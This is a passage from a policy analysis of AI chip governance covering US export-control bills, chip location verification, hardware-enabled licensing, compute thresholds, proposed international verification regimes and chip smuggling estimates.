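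A bipartisan bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of April 2026, would use that power. Its sponsors want to stop America and its partners from selling adversaries chokepoint equipment that the adversaries can't build themselves, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. American agencies would have to list the tools and factories covered within 60 days of the law's passage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing the tools. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, as Stanciuc reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*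 (2026).

The bill responds to gaps that McGuire (2025) described to a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation*. Dutch and Japanese controls are weaker than American ones, so advanced Chinese plants can still get allied tools, parts and repairs, and American toolmakers lose the business to foreign competitors. The United States already claims authority over some foreign-made equipment but exempts key allies. McGuire wanted to suspend the exemptions until those allies adopted matching rules.

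China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and about a fifth in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. ASML has a financial interest in this argument, but it has some merit. Chinese chipmakers have good reason to prefer ASML's machines while they can get them, and a ban would force them to buy from Chinese toolmakers instead. However, China is already spending heavily to replace foreign tools, and SMIC's advanced production depends on the DUV machines that the bill targets. The ban would probably hurt Chinese output first and help Chinese toolmakers later, so its value depends on whether the dangerous period comes in the next few years or well after 2030.

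The Dutch government objects that each country should set its own export rules, and it calls American rules for Dutch machines "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch parliament has written to Congress to say that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

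As of December 5, 2026, the bill is still a proposal. Its supporters plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, but negotiators haven't settled the text, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The House passed the defense bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran, as Lee wrote in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

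## From owning chips to controlling what they do

The chokepoints let a few governments influence who gets new chips, but not what the buyers do with them. To use that influence to limit dangerous AI, somebody has to register the chips, locate them, learn what they are computing, check that against a rule, and act when a developer breaks the rule. Some of these steps need only officials and paperwork, while others need a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a feature of a chip or server that reports or limits where or how it is used.

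Ansari reviewed 20 such measures and rated each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The table sorts the main ones by step and largely follows those ratings.

| Step | In use | Partly built or tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Customs data, cloud billing records | Nvidia's inventory of enrolled chips | A government register of every advanced chip |
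| Locate | Physical inspections | Signal timing on some Nvidia chips | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Learn the use | Power meters, software that recognizes training | Signed reports from single chips | Meters that count FLOP, taps between chips |
| Judge | Reporting thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP | None | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Enforce | Export controls, suspension of cloud accounts | Paid unlocking of features on Intel processors | Expiring licenses, limits on linking chips |

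### Registering and locating chips

A register would give every advanced chip an ID at the factory and record each owner until the chip is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari rates this as near-term. The work is mostly administrative, and fewer than two dozen plants could make the relevant chips in 2023. The millions of chips already sold are harder to register because officials would depend on owners to declare them.

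A register shows where a chip is supposed to be, but smugglers can falsify it. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can track a crate, but they are little use once someone has unpacked the chips.

Ping-based location verification works on chips in use. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometers away. Several servers in different places narrow the area further. A dishonest owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make the answer travel faster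 than light. The main way to cheat is to extract the secret key and have a machine in a permitted country answer in place of a chip somewhere else.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software-only location verification would be feasible and fairly cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who, with two colleagues, had compared five kinds of location check. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met their standards for accuracy and security. They then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a supplement. He sees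 the main benefits of location checks as giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data center from its neighbor. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that tracking chips isn't feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little because a server in Singapore might serve an American company or a middleman with ties to China. The first objection looks weaker now that Nvidia has a working system, but the second holds because no location check can identify the person using the chip.

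### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

To use Nvidia's system, Fleet Intelligence, the owner of a data center installs a small program on its servers. The program sends Nvidia data on each chip's power use, temperature, faults and workload. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The program also checks that nobody has tampered with the chip. According to Nvidia, the chip measures its own firmware (its built-in software) and signs the result with a certificate based on Nvidia's keys, and an Nvidia server compares the result with the expected values. This check runs daily or on demand, but only on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older H100s can send data but can't provide proof that it is genuine.

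Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, as part of an expansion of its export-control compliance. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has given no starting date and hasn't explained what will happen to companies that refuse. The system covers just over 100,000 chips, or less than 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. Smugglers won't install the software voluntarily, so it will catch them mainly if Nvidia tracks which chips should be reporting and investigates those that aren't. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told a Senate committee in December that no company could stop smuggling alone.

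The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that Congress has been considering since May 2025, would make checks of this kind a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. It would give the Commerce Department a year from the law's passage, rather than the original bill's 180 days, to require every exported advanced chip to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

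The bill doesn't necessarily require anything inside the chip. The options in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) include on-site audits, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, and ping-based checks. The Commerce Department would decide which were acceptable. Companies would also have to report chips that failed a check or showed signs of tampering. The department would then have two years to study stronger mechanisms and could require them up to two years after that, so if the bill passed this month, they might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which gives a dishonest owner time to move the evidence. The Commerce Department could fix this weakness in its own rules.

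The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could certainly do it. Foster has nothing in writing, but Fleet Intelligence makes his account plausible. Like the MATCH Act, the bill is part of the negotiations over the annual defense bill and isn't yet law. It would apply only to exported chips, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

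### Learning what the chips compute

Cloud companies already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so they can calculate an upper limit on the FLOP each customer used without looking at the customer's code. But a customer can split a job among several companies that don't share their records, and a developer with its own data center has no cloud company to report on it.

Software can also estimate what kind of work a cluster is doing from its power use, network traffic and memory use. Ansari cites a program that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even that error rate would produce many false alarms. If 50 out of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the program was wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it would flag about 48 training runs and 48 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against developers who disguise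 their work.

The chips themselves could provide better evidence. Nvidia's H100 has a sealed mode, called Confidential Computing, that can produce a signed record of the software the chip is running without exposing the data. In principle, a developer could use that record to prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test. But the H100's version covers work on a single chip, and a frontier training run uses many thousands.

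Researchers have also proposed a meter that would count a chip's operations. The H100 already has such counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. One proposal, FlexHEG, would seal the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving it. The device would erase its secret keys if anyone opened the enclosure. Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter.

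Another approach is to check the training run after the fact. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for those intervals and sees whether the parameters come out the same. If the developer has forged a fraction *f* of the intervals and the inspector repeats *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one forgery is:

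1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of a training run's intervals are forged and inspectors repeat 60 intervals, they have about a 95% chance of catching a forgery. This assumes that a repeat always exposes a forgery, which is not yet true. The method also can't detect a training run that the developer never declared, so inspectors would have to account for everything else the chips did.

### What the legal thresholds require

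Once a regulator knows how much compute a developer has used, it needs a threshold to compare that amount with. Three governments have set such thresholds for training compute in laws or executive orders.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | In force |
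| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers must publish safety information at release and report critical incidents; those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to tell the government about the training run, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

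Under the EU law, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The American order also covered hardware directly. Anyone with a cluster that had fast enough connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report it. By the 8-bit measure, that is about 50,000 H100s, less than a twentieth of Colossus 2.

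None of these rules caps compute, so a developer can train a model of any size if it does the required testing and reporting. The European Commission comes closest to direct control, because it can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. That power doesn't stop the training, though. Better algorithms also let developers train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold.

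### Stopping the chips

Today's enforcement tools are administrative. Governments can refuse export licenses, and cloud companies can suspend a customer's account. Neither helps against a developer that already owns its chips, so researchers have proposed building enforcement into the hardware.

One idea is a license that expires after the chip has performed a set number of operations. To renew it, the owner would send a licensing authority a random number generated by the chip, and the authority would sign it. The chip would then check the signature against a key built into its circuits and refill its allowance of operations. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old license. An H100 running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed would use up an allowance of 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. In one version of the scheme, a chip with an expired license falls to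 1% of its normal performance.

Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock, so the basic idea is commercially proven. A version that could withstand a hostile government with the chip in its laboratory is much harder to build. One design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with its own license check and control over a piece of essential circuitry, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Such a license limits how much a chip computes, but not what the computation is for. Ten thousand chips with an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP each could still train a 10²⁵ FLOP model together, unless the authority also controlled who received the licenses.

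Large training runs need much faster connections between chips than inference usually does, and limits on linking chips rely on this difference. Ansari describes a proposal to let chips communicate at full speed within an approved group but at less than one gigabyte per second with anything outside it, compared with 900 for the H100's fastest links. The owner could then use the chips to serve customers but not easily combine them for a frontier training run. No chip on sale has such a limit, and nobody has worked out what speed would stop frontier training without also hurting ordinary scientific computing. New methods of training over slow connections are also making the idea less useful. Ansari rates the proposal as speculative.

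The political objections are at least as serious as the technical ones. Whoever issues the licenses could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories, and anyone who stole the signing key might be able to do the same. Ansari mentions proposals that would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but no one has worked out the details.

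China has already objected to the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors" (hidden means of access) in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' demands for tracking and claimed that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and the complaint served the government's aim of getting Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the worry is reasonable, since some of these proposals would create a remote switch under American control. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also asks whether the Chip Security Act would damage foreign trust in American technology. Fleet Intelligence avoids part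 of this problem because it only reads data and can't change a chip's settings, but for the same reason it can't stop what a chip is doing.

### The strictest proposal

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose using these tools to halt progress at the frontier. They believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

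The ban would be very strict. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used about 38 times the permitted amount of training compute, and Grok 4 used about 500 times. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models trained at the limit more capable. For the second reason, they would also ban some research on algorithms. Monitoring chips could not enforce that ban, so they propose interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

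Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, using sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips there, and on-chip mechanisms might later do some of their work.

The 16-chip limit makes sense in light of what such a cluster can do. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers that developers have commonly used for training. At 40% utilization, a year's work comes to:

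16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

An unmonitored cluster would therefore need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, or half that if it could train entirely with 8-bit numbers. The size limit is the main barrier to breaking the ban with a single cluster, though someone who managed to combine several could reach 10²⁴ sooner. The lower threshold of 10²² FLOP is much easier to evade. The same 16 chips would reach it in 18 days, so an owner could skip the approval process with little chance of discovery. In about six months they would reach 10²³, the level at which the revoked American order required reports on biological models. The agreement is much better suited to preventing superintelligence than to preventing the training of small, specialized models that could help someone make a weapon.

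Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They also accept that it would give up America's lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. That depends on whether the United States and China could check each other's compliance.

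### Checking a rival's data centers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined that problem by reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts. They consider the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their findings don't cover MIRI's 16-chip clusters. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declarations about its AI work were true, that the declared work complied with the rules, that known data centers weren't doing undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centers.

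Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, largely independent of one another:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, combined with repeats of parts of the declared work
- programs that encourage whistleblowers
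- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but a country would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed or made. Taps and sensors avoid some of this problem because both sides could examine them. Engineers could also attach some versions to chips already in use. The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small, carefully chosen team in an authoritarian country might keep a violation secret for a long time.

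The layers give more protection together than separately. If each had an even chance of detecting a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. They aren't fully independent, because nobody can attach taps or sensors to a data center that nobody has found. Finding hidden sites depends on intelligence, whistleblowers and good records of where the chips went.

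Much of the technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around all three technical layers until there is substantial progress on many problems. Researchers don't yet know how to prove, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared. They also need ways to detect code and data designed to fool an inspector who repeats part of a training run. Engineers still have to design or identify suitable taps and sensors, build tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and set up small computing clusters that both sides trust to analyze the results. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but few have been seriously tested against people trying to cheat.

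Ansari reaches a similar conclusion, that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, and suggests a more modest standard. International nuclear inspectors try to make cheating detectable rather than impossible, and chip designers could likewise aim for hardware that reveals tampering even if it can't prevent it.

The schedule is still tight. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the second stage might take only two years, because new chips would by then make up 84% of the world's compute. Even so, a project started now would finish between mid-2030 and the end of 2032, when China may no longer depend on foreign factories. Taps and sensors could be ready sooner because they don't require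 a new generation of chips, but someone would have to pay to develop them before any treaty required them.

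## Whom chip controls slow down

Most of those mechanisms are years away. The hardware controls that governments already enforce on a large scale are export controls, which apply to chips that leave a country. An American developer that keeps its machines at home can use as many as it can buy or rent. Export controls slow developers who are already behind but barely affect the leaders, and may even help the leaders a little.

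### Export controls since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, including the H100. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H800, a version with slower links to other chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the rule to the H800 by dropping the test of link speed. It also began requiring licenses for sales to dozens more countries through which chips might reach China.

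The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, went much further. It let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, capped how many most other countries could import, and kept chips from China and other adversaries. Even this rule set no limit on how many chips American companies could use at home. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, just before most of it would have applied.

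David Feith, a former National Security Council official who wants stricter controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule had absorbed older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Once nobody was enforcing the rule, a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which its parent in China could not. The Commerce Department announced on May 31, 2026, that such sales need a license.

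Policy on direct sales to China changed repeatedly. The Trump administration blocked the made-for-China H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved the much stronger H200 in December. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department would consider each license separately, and China could receive at most half the volume that American customers bought. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes the change as the end of a years-long bipartisan consensus. Yet China had received no H200s by April. Feith suggests that Beijing may want its developers to rely on Huawei, or that they were holding out for something better. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under license, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

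In December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would put limits on chip exports into law. Mast says in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) that Congress should oversee chip sales to adversaries as it oversees arms sales. The bill would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. For weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to license each sale and certify that it wouldn't undermine American supply, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Congress would then have 30 days to block the license.

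On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. None of the three is law yet. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, sees as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress will pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

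No rule in force limits how much compute a leading American developer may use, and these bills wouldn't change that. The Overwatch Act, like the controls before it, governs exports and transfers abroad. The thresholds in Californian and European law don't cap compute either.

### Where the refused chips go

Nvidia can sell nearly every leading chip it makes, so if it can't sell a chip to China, another customer buys it, most often an American one. Export controls could therefore speed up the leaders while they slow China.

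Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, told a Senate subcommittee that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been in China (Allen 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). But his evidence about lost sales concerns chipmaking tools rather than chips. Roger Dassen, finance chief of the toolmaker ASML, told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from world demand for wafers, regardless of which country produces them. Allen infers that the controls changed who bought advanced tools but left total demand largely unchanged.

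The same should hold for AI chips as long as they are scarce. Chip designers are competing for high-bandwidth memory, and Allen reports that even Google's eight-year-old AI chips are fully in use. American lawmakers clearly believe that Chinese and American buyers draw on the same supply. Senator Banks, who sponsors the Overwatch Act in the Senate, earlier proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying advanced chips. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators removed it from that year's defense bill after Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied for its removal.

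The help to the leaders is probably modest, though. Suppose that without controls China would have obtained 25% of the world's new AI compute, and that with them it gets 10%, about its share since 2022. The 25% is a guess, but by Nvidia's account China provided a fifth to a quarter of its data center revenue before the October 2023 rule. If the total supply is fixed, everyone else's share rises from 75% to 90%:

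90 ÷ 75 = 1.2

World compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a 20% gain equals roughly two and a half months of growth. China's share falls by a factor of 2.5, which equals a full year of growth. The controls in this example therefore set China back about five times as far as they move everyone else ahead. The estimate of two and a half months is probably too high, because TSMC and the memory makers would have built more capacity if Chinese customers had been bidding too.

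Allen's claim about the million-chip cluster looks too strong for a similar reason. According to the same testimony, five American companies are expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, without direction from Washington. That would pay for a dozen sites like Colossus 2, which has already passed a million H100 equivalents. American companies would probably have reached a million chips first anyway, though by a smaller margin.

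### How far behind the laggards are

China has far less computing power than the United States, but its models aren't far behind. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models trail by about the same margin, at least in hacking, partly because many of them are Chinese. A control that slows Chinese developers therefore also delays when anyone can download a model with a given ability.

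The compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, so seven months corresponds to a 2.6-fold difference in training compute:

5^(7/12) ≈ 2.6

That is close to the 2.5-fold loss in the example above, so export controls could in principle account for the whole gap. Chinese executives blame the shortage of chips. Allen quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called limited computing resources "the most severe problem". Allen also quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that the obstacle was the chip bans and never money. Executives have an obvious reason to blame a foreign government when they fall behind, but Feith points out that Chinese firms and brokers also go to great lengths to smuggle the chips, which they would be unlikely to do if they had plenty.

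Other causes could also explain the gap. American developers started earlier and have much more money to spend. DeepSeek lost time trying to train on Huawei's hardware, and if Beijing did discourage purchases of the H200, part of the chip shortage results from China's own policy. Nobody has separated these causes, and we can't observe how China would have done without export controls.

The small size of the gap is harder to explain. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If training compute followed the same ratio and nothing else mattered, China would be more than 14 months behind, twice the actual average. Chinese developers can put more of their chips into a few training runs if they have fewer customers to serve, and they can read published research. They also use distillation, which means training a model on a leading model's answers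 to many questions. Feith calls this theft and says Chinese developers do it at scale. Rented and smuggled chips would narrow the gap further.

The true gap may also be wider than it looks. American developers may spend months testing a finished model before release, and a developer can tune a model to well-known tests so that its scores overstate how well it works in ordinary use.

### What a lead is worth for safety

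A lead could make AI safer if the leader used it to slow down. Testing a system properly takes time, and a developer whose rival is a week behind has very little. If the lead is *L* months and the leader cuts its speed to a fraction *s* of its rival's, the rival draws level after

*L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months

If a developer had a seven-month lead, its rival would catch up in seven months if the leader stopped completely, or in 14 if it continued at half speed. The rival would probably slow down too, because it learns partly from the leader's models and would have nothing new to distill if the leader stopped releasing stronger ones. Export controls give the leader more time by making it harder for the rival to catch up.

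But the leaders are also racing each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each lose their place to one of the others, and a seven-month lead over China doesn't protect them from that. They could use those months safely only if they all slowed down together, which they haven't done so far. The United States has been ahead throughout the period Epoch AI measured, and its developers' training runs have kept growing.

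Export controls also don't restrict the handful of American companies that build the most capable systems, which are the most likely source of a misaligned system that people can't stop. Feith tells senators that strict controls abroad are consistent with light regulation at home, since they let American companies thrive while denying China the means to threaten them. In the same testimony, Feith warns that Anthropic's Mythos model shows how powerful AI hacking may become, and expects similar developments in biology. Mythos, the system that alarms Feith most, is American, but Feith's remedy is to keep such abilities away from China.

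The controls may also intensify the AI race. Scott opened the December hearing by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Overwatch Act would have the Commerce Department write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Politicians who defend chip controls as a way to win will find it awkward to ask the winner to slow down, though it can be done. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called at the same hearing both for an end to "unlimited development" of AI and for keeping chips from the Chinese military.

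China sees the controls as hostile. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) treats the plan to put the three bills into the defense bill as a new escalation. Allen traces the reaction to April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecom company, and Chinese leaders took it as proof that the country had to rely on itself. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology, before any significant American control applied to the company.

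But Allen distinguishes the desire for independence from success in achieving it. China came to dominate solar cells without American export controls to provoke it, and Allen thinks no change in American policy would persuade it to stop trying to make its own chips. This is a good answer to the charge that controls created China's chip industry, but a weaker one to the worry that they encourage haste. A government that believes its rival means to keep it behind for good has more reason to skip safety tests, even if it already planned to make its own chips. Nobody has measured this effect, and it may be small.

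A lead would be very valuable if the leaders had to use some of it for safety. Without that requirement, export controls probably influence which country first builds a dangerous system more than whether anyone builds one.

### Jensen Huang's case for selling abroad

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell chips more widely. He told the Senate committee that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology, provided that America gets the most advanced chips first and more of them than anyone else. He didn't ask in that statement for permission to sell to China, but in May 2025 he had called the export controls a failure. The reasoning is that developers write software for the chips they have. If Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses customers and the experience it would gain from serving them, while Nvidia earns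 money for research.

Feith replies that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong thing to measure. Chinese companies with better chips would train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell both around the world in competition with American ones. Allen answers with a thought experiment in which the United States offers to sell China its nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy what it could and continue its own program, and the extra revenue would do little for the American lead. Allen admits that the example is extreme. The comparison also fits chips poorly in one respect, because Huawei already knows how to design a good chip but lacks the factory to make it.

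Nvidia has a large stake in the question. It earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal, although it has told investors to expect nothing from that market. The H200 episode also weakens Huang's argument, because months passed without a delivery once Washington was willing to allow sales. If Beijing was keeping the chips out to protect Huawei, American sales can't keep China dependent for long.

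The argument is stronger on grounds that Huang didn't raise. A supplier can make location checks a condition of sale, and two governments could more easily verify an agreement if both used chips that their inspectors understood. The United States would lose these opportunities if China ran its AI entirely on Huawei's chips. But chips keep working for years after a sale, so the United States couldn't take the computing power back if relations got worse. China's regulator already suspects Nvidia of hiding back doors in its chips, and would be unlikely to welcome checks that the United States had designed.

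### What would bind the leaders

| Measure | What it would require | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic license | Approval before a company starts a very large training run or data center | Congress |
| Compute cap | No training run above a fixed number of FLOP | Congress |
| Cloud conditions | Owners of data centers refuse to host unapproved runs | Congress, or the owners themselves |
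| Agreement with China | The same limits in both countries, with inspections | The president, with the Senate for a treaty |

A cap would restrict the leaders severely. At a third of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 16 days, so a limit at that level would leave most of the site's training capacity unused. It would also give others a fixed target, which Huawei's Horinger data center could on paper reach in about seven months. Export controls would help with loss of control here, because the fewer chips a rival has, the longer American developers could stay under a cap before the rival passed them.

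The Commerce Department can't simply apply its export rules to chips that stay in the United States, because the rules cover chips that cross a border or change hands abroad. Biden used the 1950 Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers, but the courts probably wouldn't let a president use it to cap training. States could impose their own conditions, and they and local utilities have some control over land and electricity, but a company that dislikes one state's terms can build in another.

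That leaves Congress, which has found it much easier to restrict China. In September, lawmakers agreed on little about how to address AI's risks, Nix (2026) reports in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*. By late November they had produced several proposals but no consensus bill, partly because committees were fighting over who should lead, according to Faisal (2026) in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. One of the proposals, the FRONTIER Act, would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. Over the same months, the three chip bills won support from both parties. An export ban mostly costs Chinese developers and a few suppliers, while a domestic cap would cost the companies driving American investment.

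The owners of the hardware could restrict its use without a law. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so a cloud company could refuse to host a run that had failed a safety test. But it would lose the business to a competitor, and Google is itself a frontier developer. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could also, in principle, withhold the machines, chips and memory that American companies need. But they depend on the United States for customers and, to varying degrees, for their defense, so they seem very unlikely to try.

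An agreement with China would answer American companies' best objection to a cap, which is that China would overtake them. China is unlikely to accept limits that fix its present share of the world's chips. It might accept the same FLOP limit for everyone, since American developers would reach it first, but the United States might refuse for the same reason.

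## How much compute leaks through smuggling and cloud rental

A cap or a treaty can limit only the chips that governments can find, and four years of export controls show how hard chips are to track. Chinese developers get access to restricted chips mainly through smugglers, who bring them into China, and through cloud companies elsewhere, which rent them out over the internet. Smuggling breaks American law, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

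### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the compute inside China and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, first from chips that left legal channels outside China, then from dealers' sales inside China. The two results should roughly agree because smuggled chips have to pass through both stages.

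Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, with the computing power of 282,000 Nvidia H100s. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nine-tenths of the total, and no court had ruled on either when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

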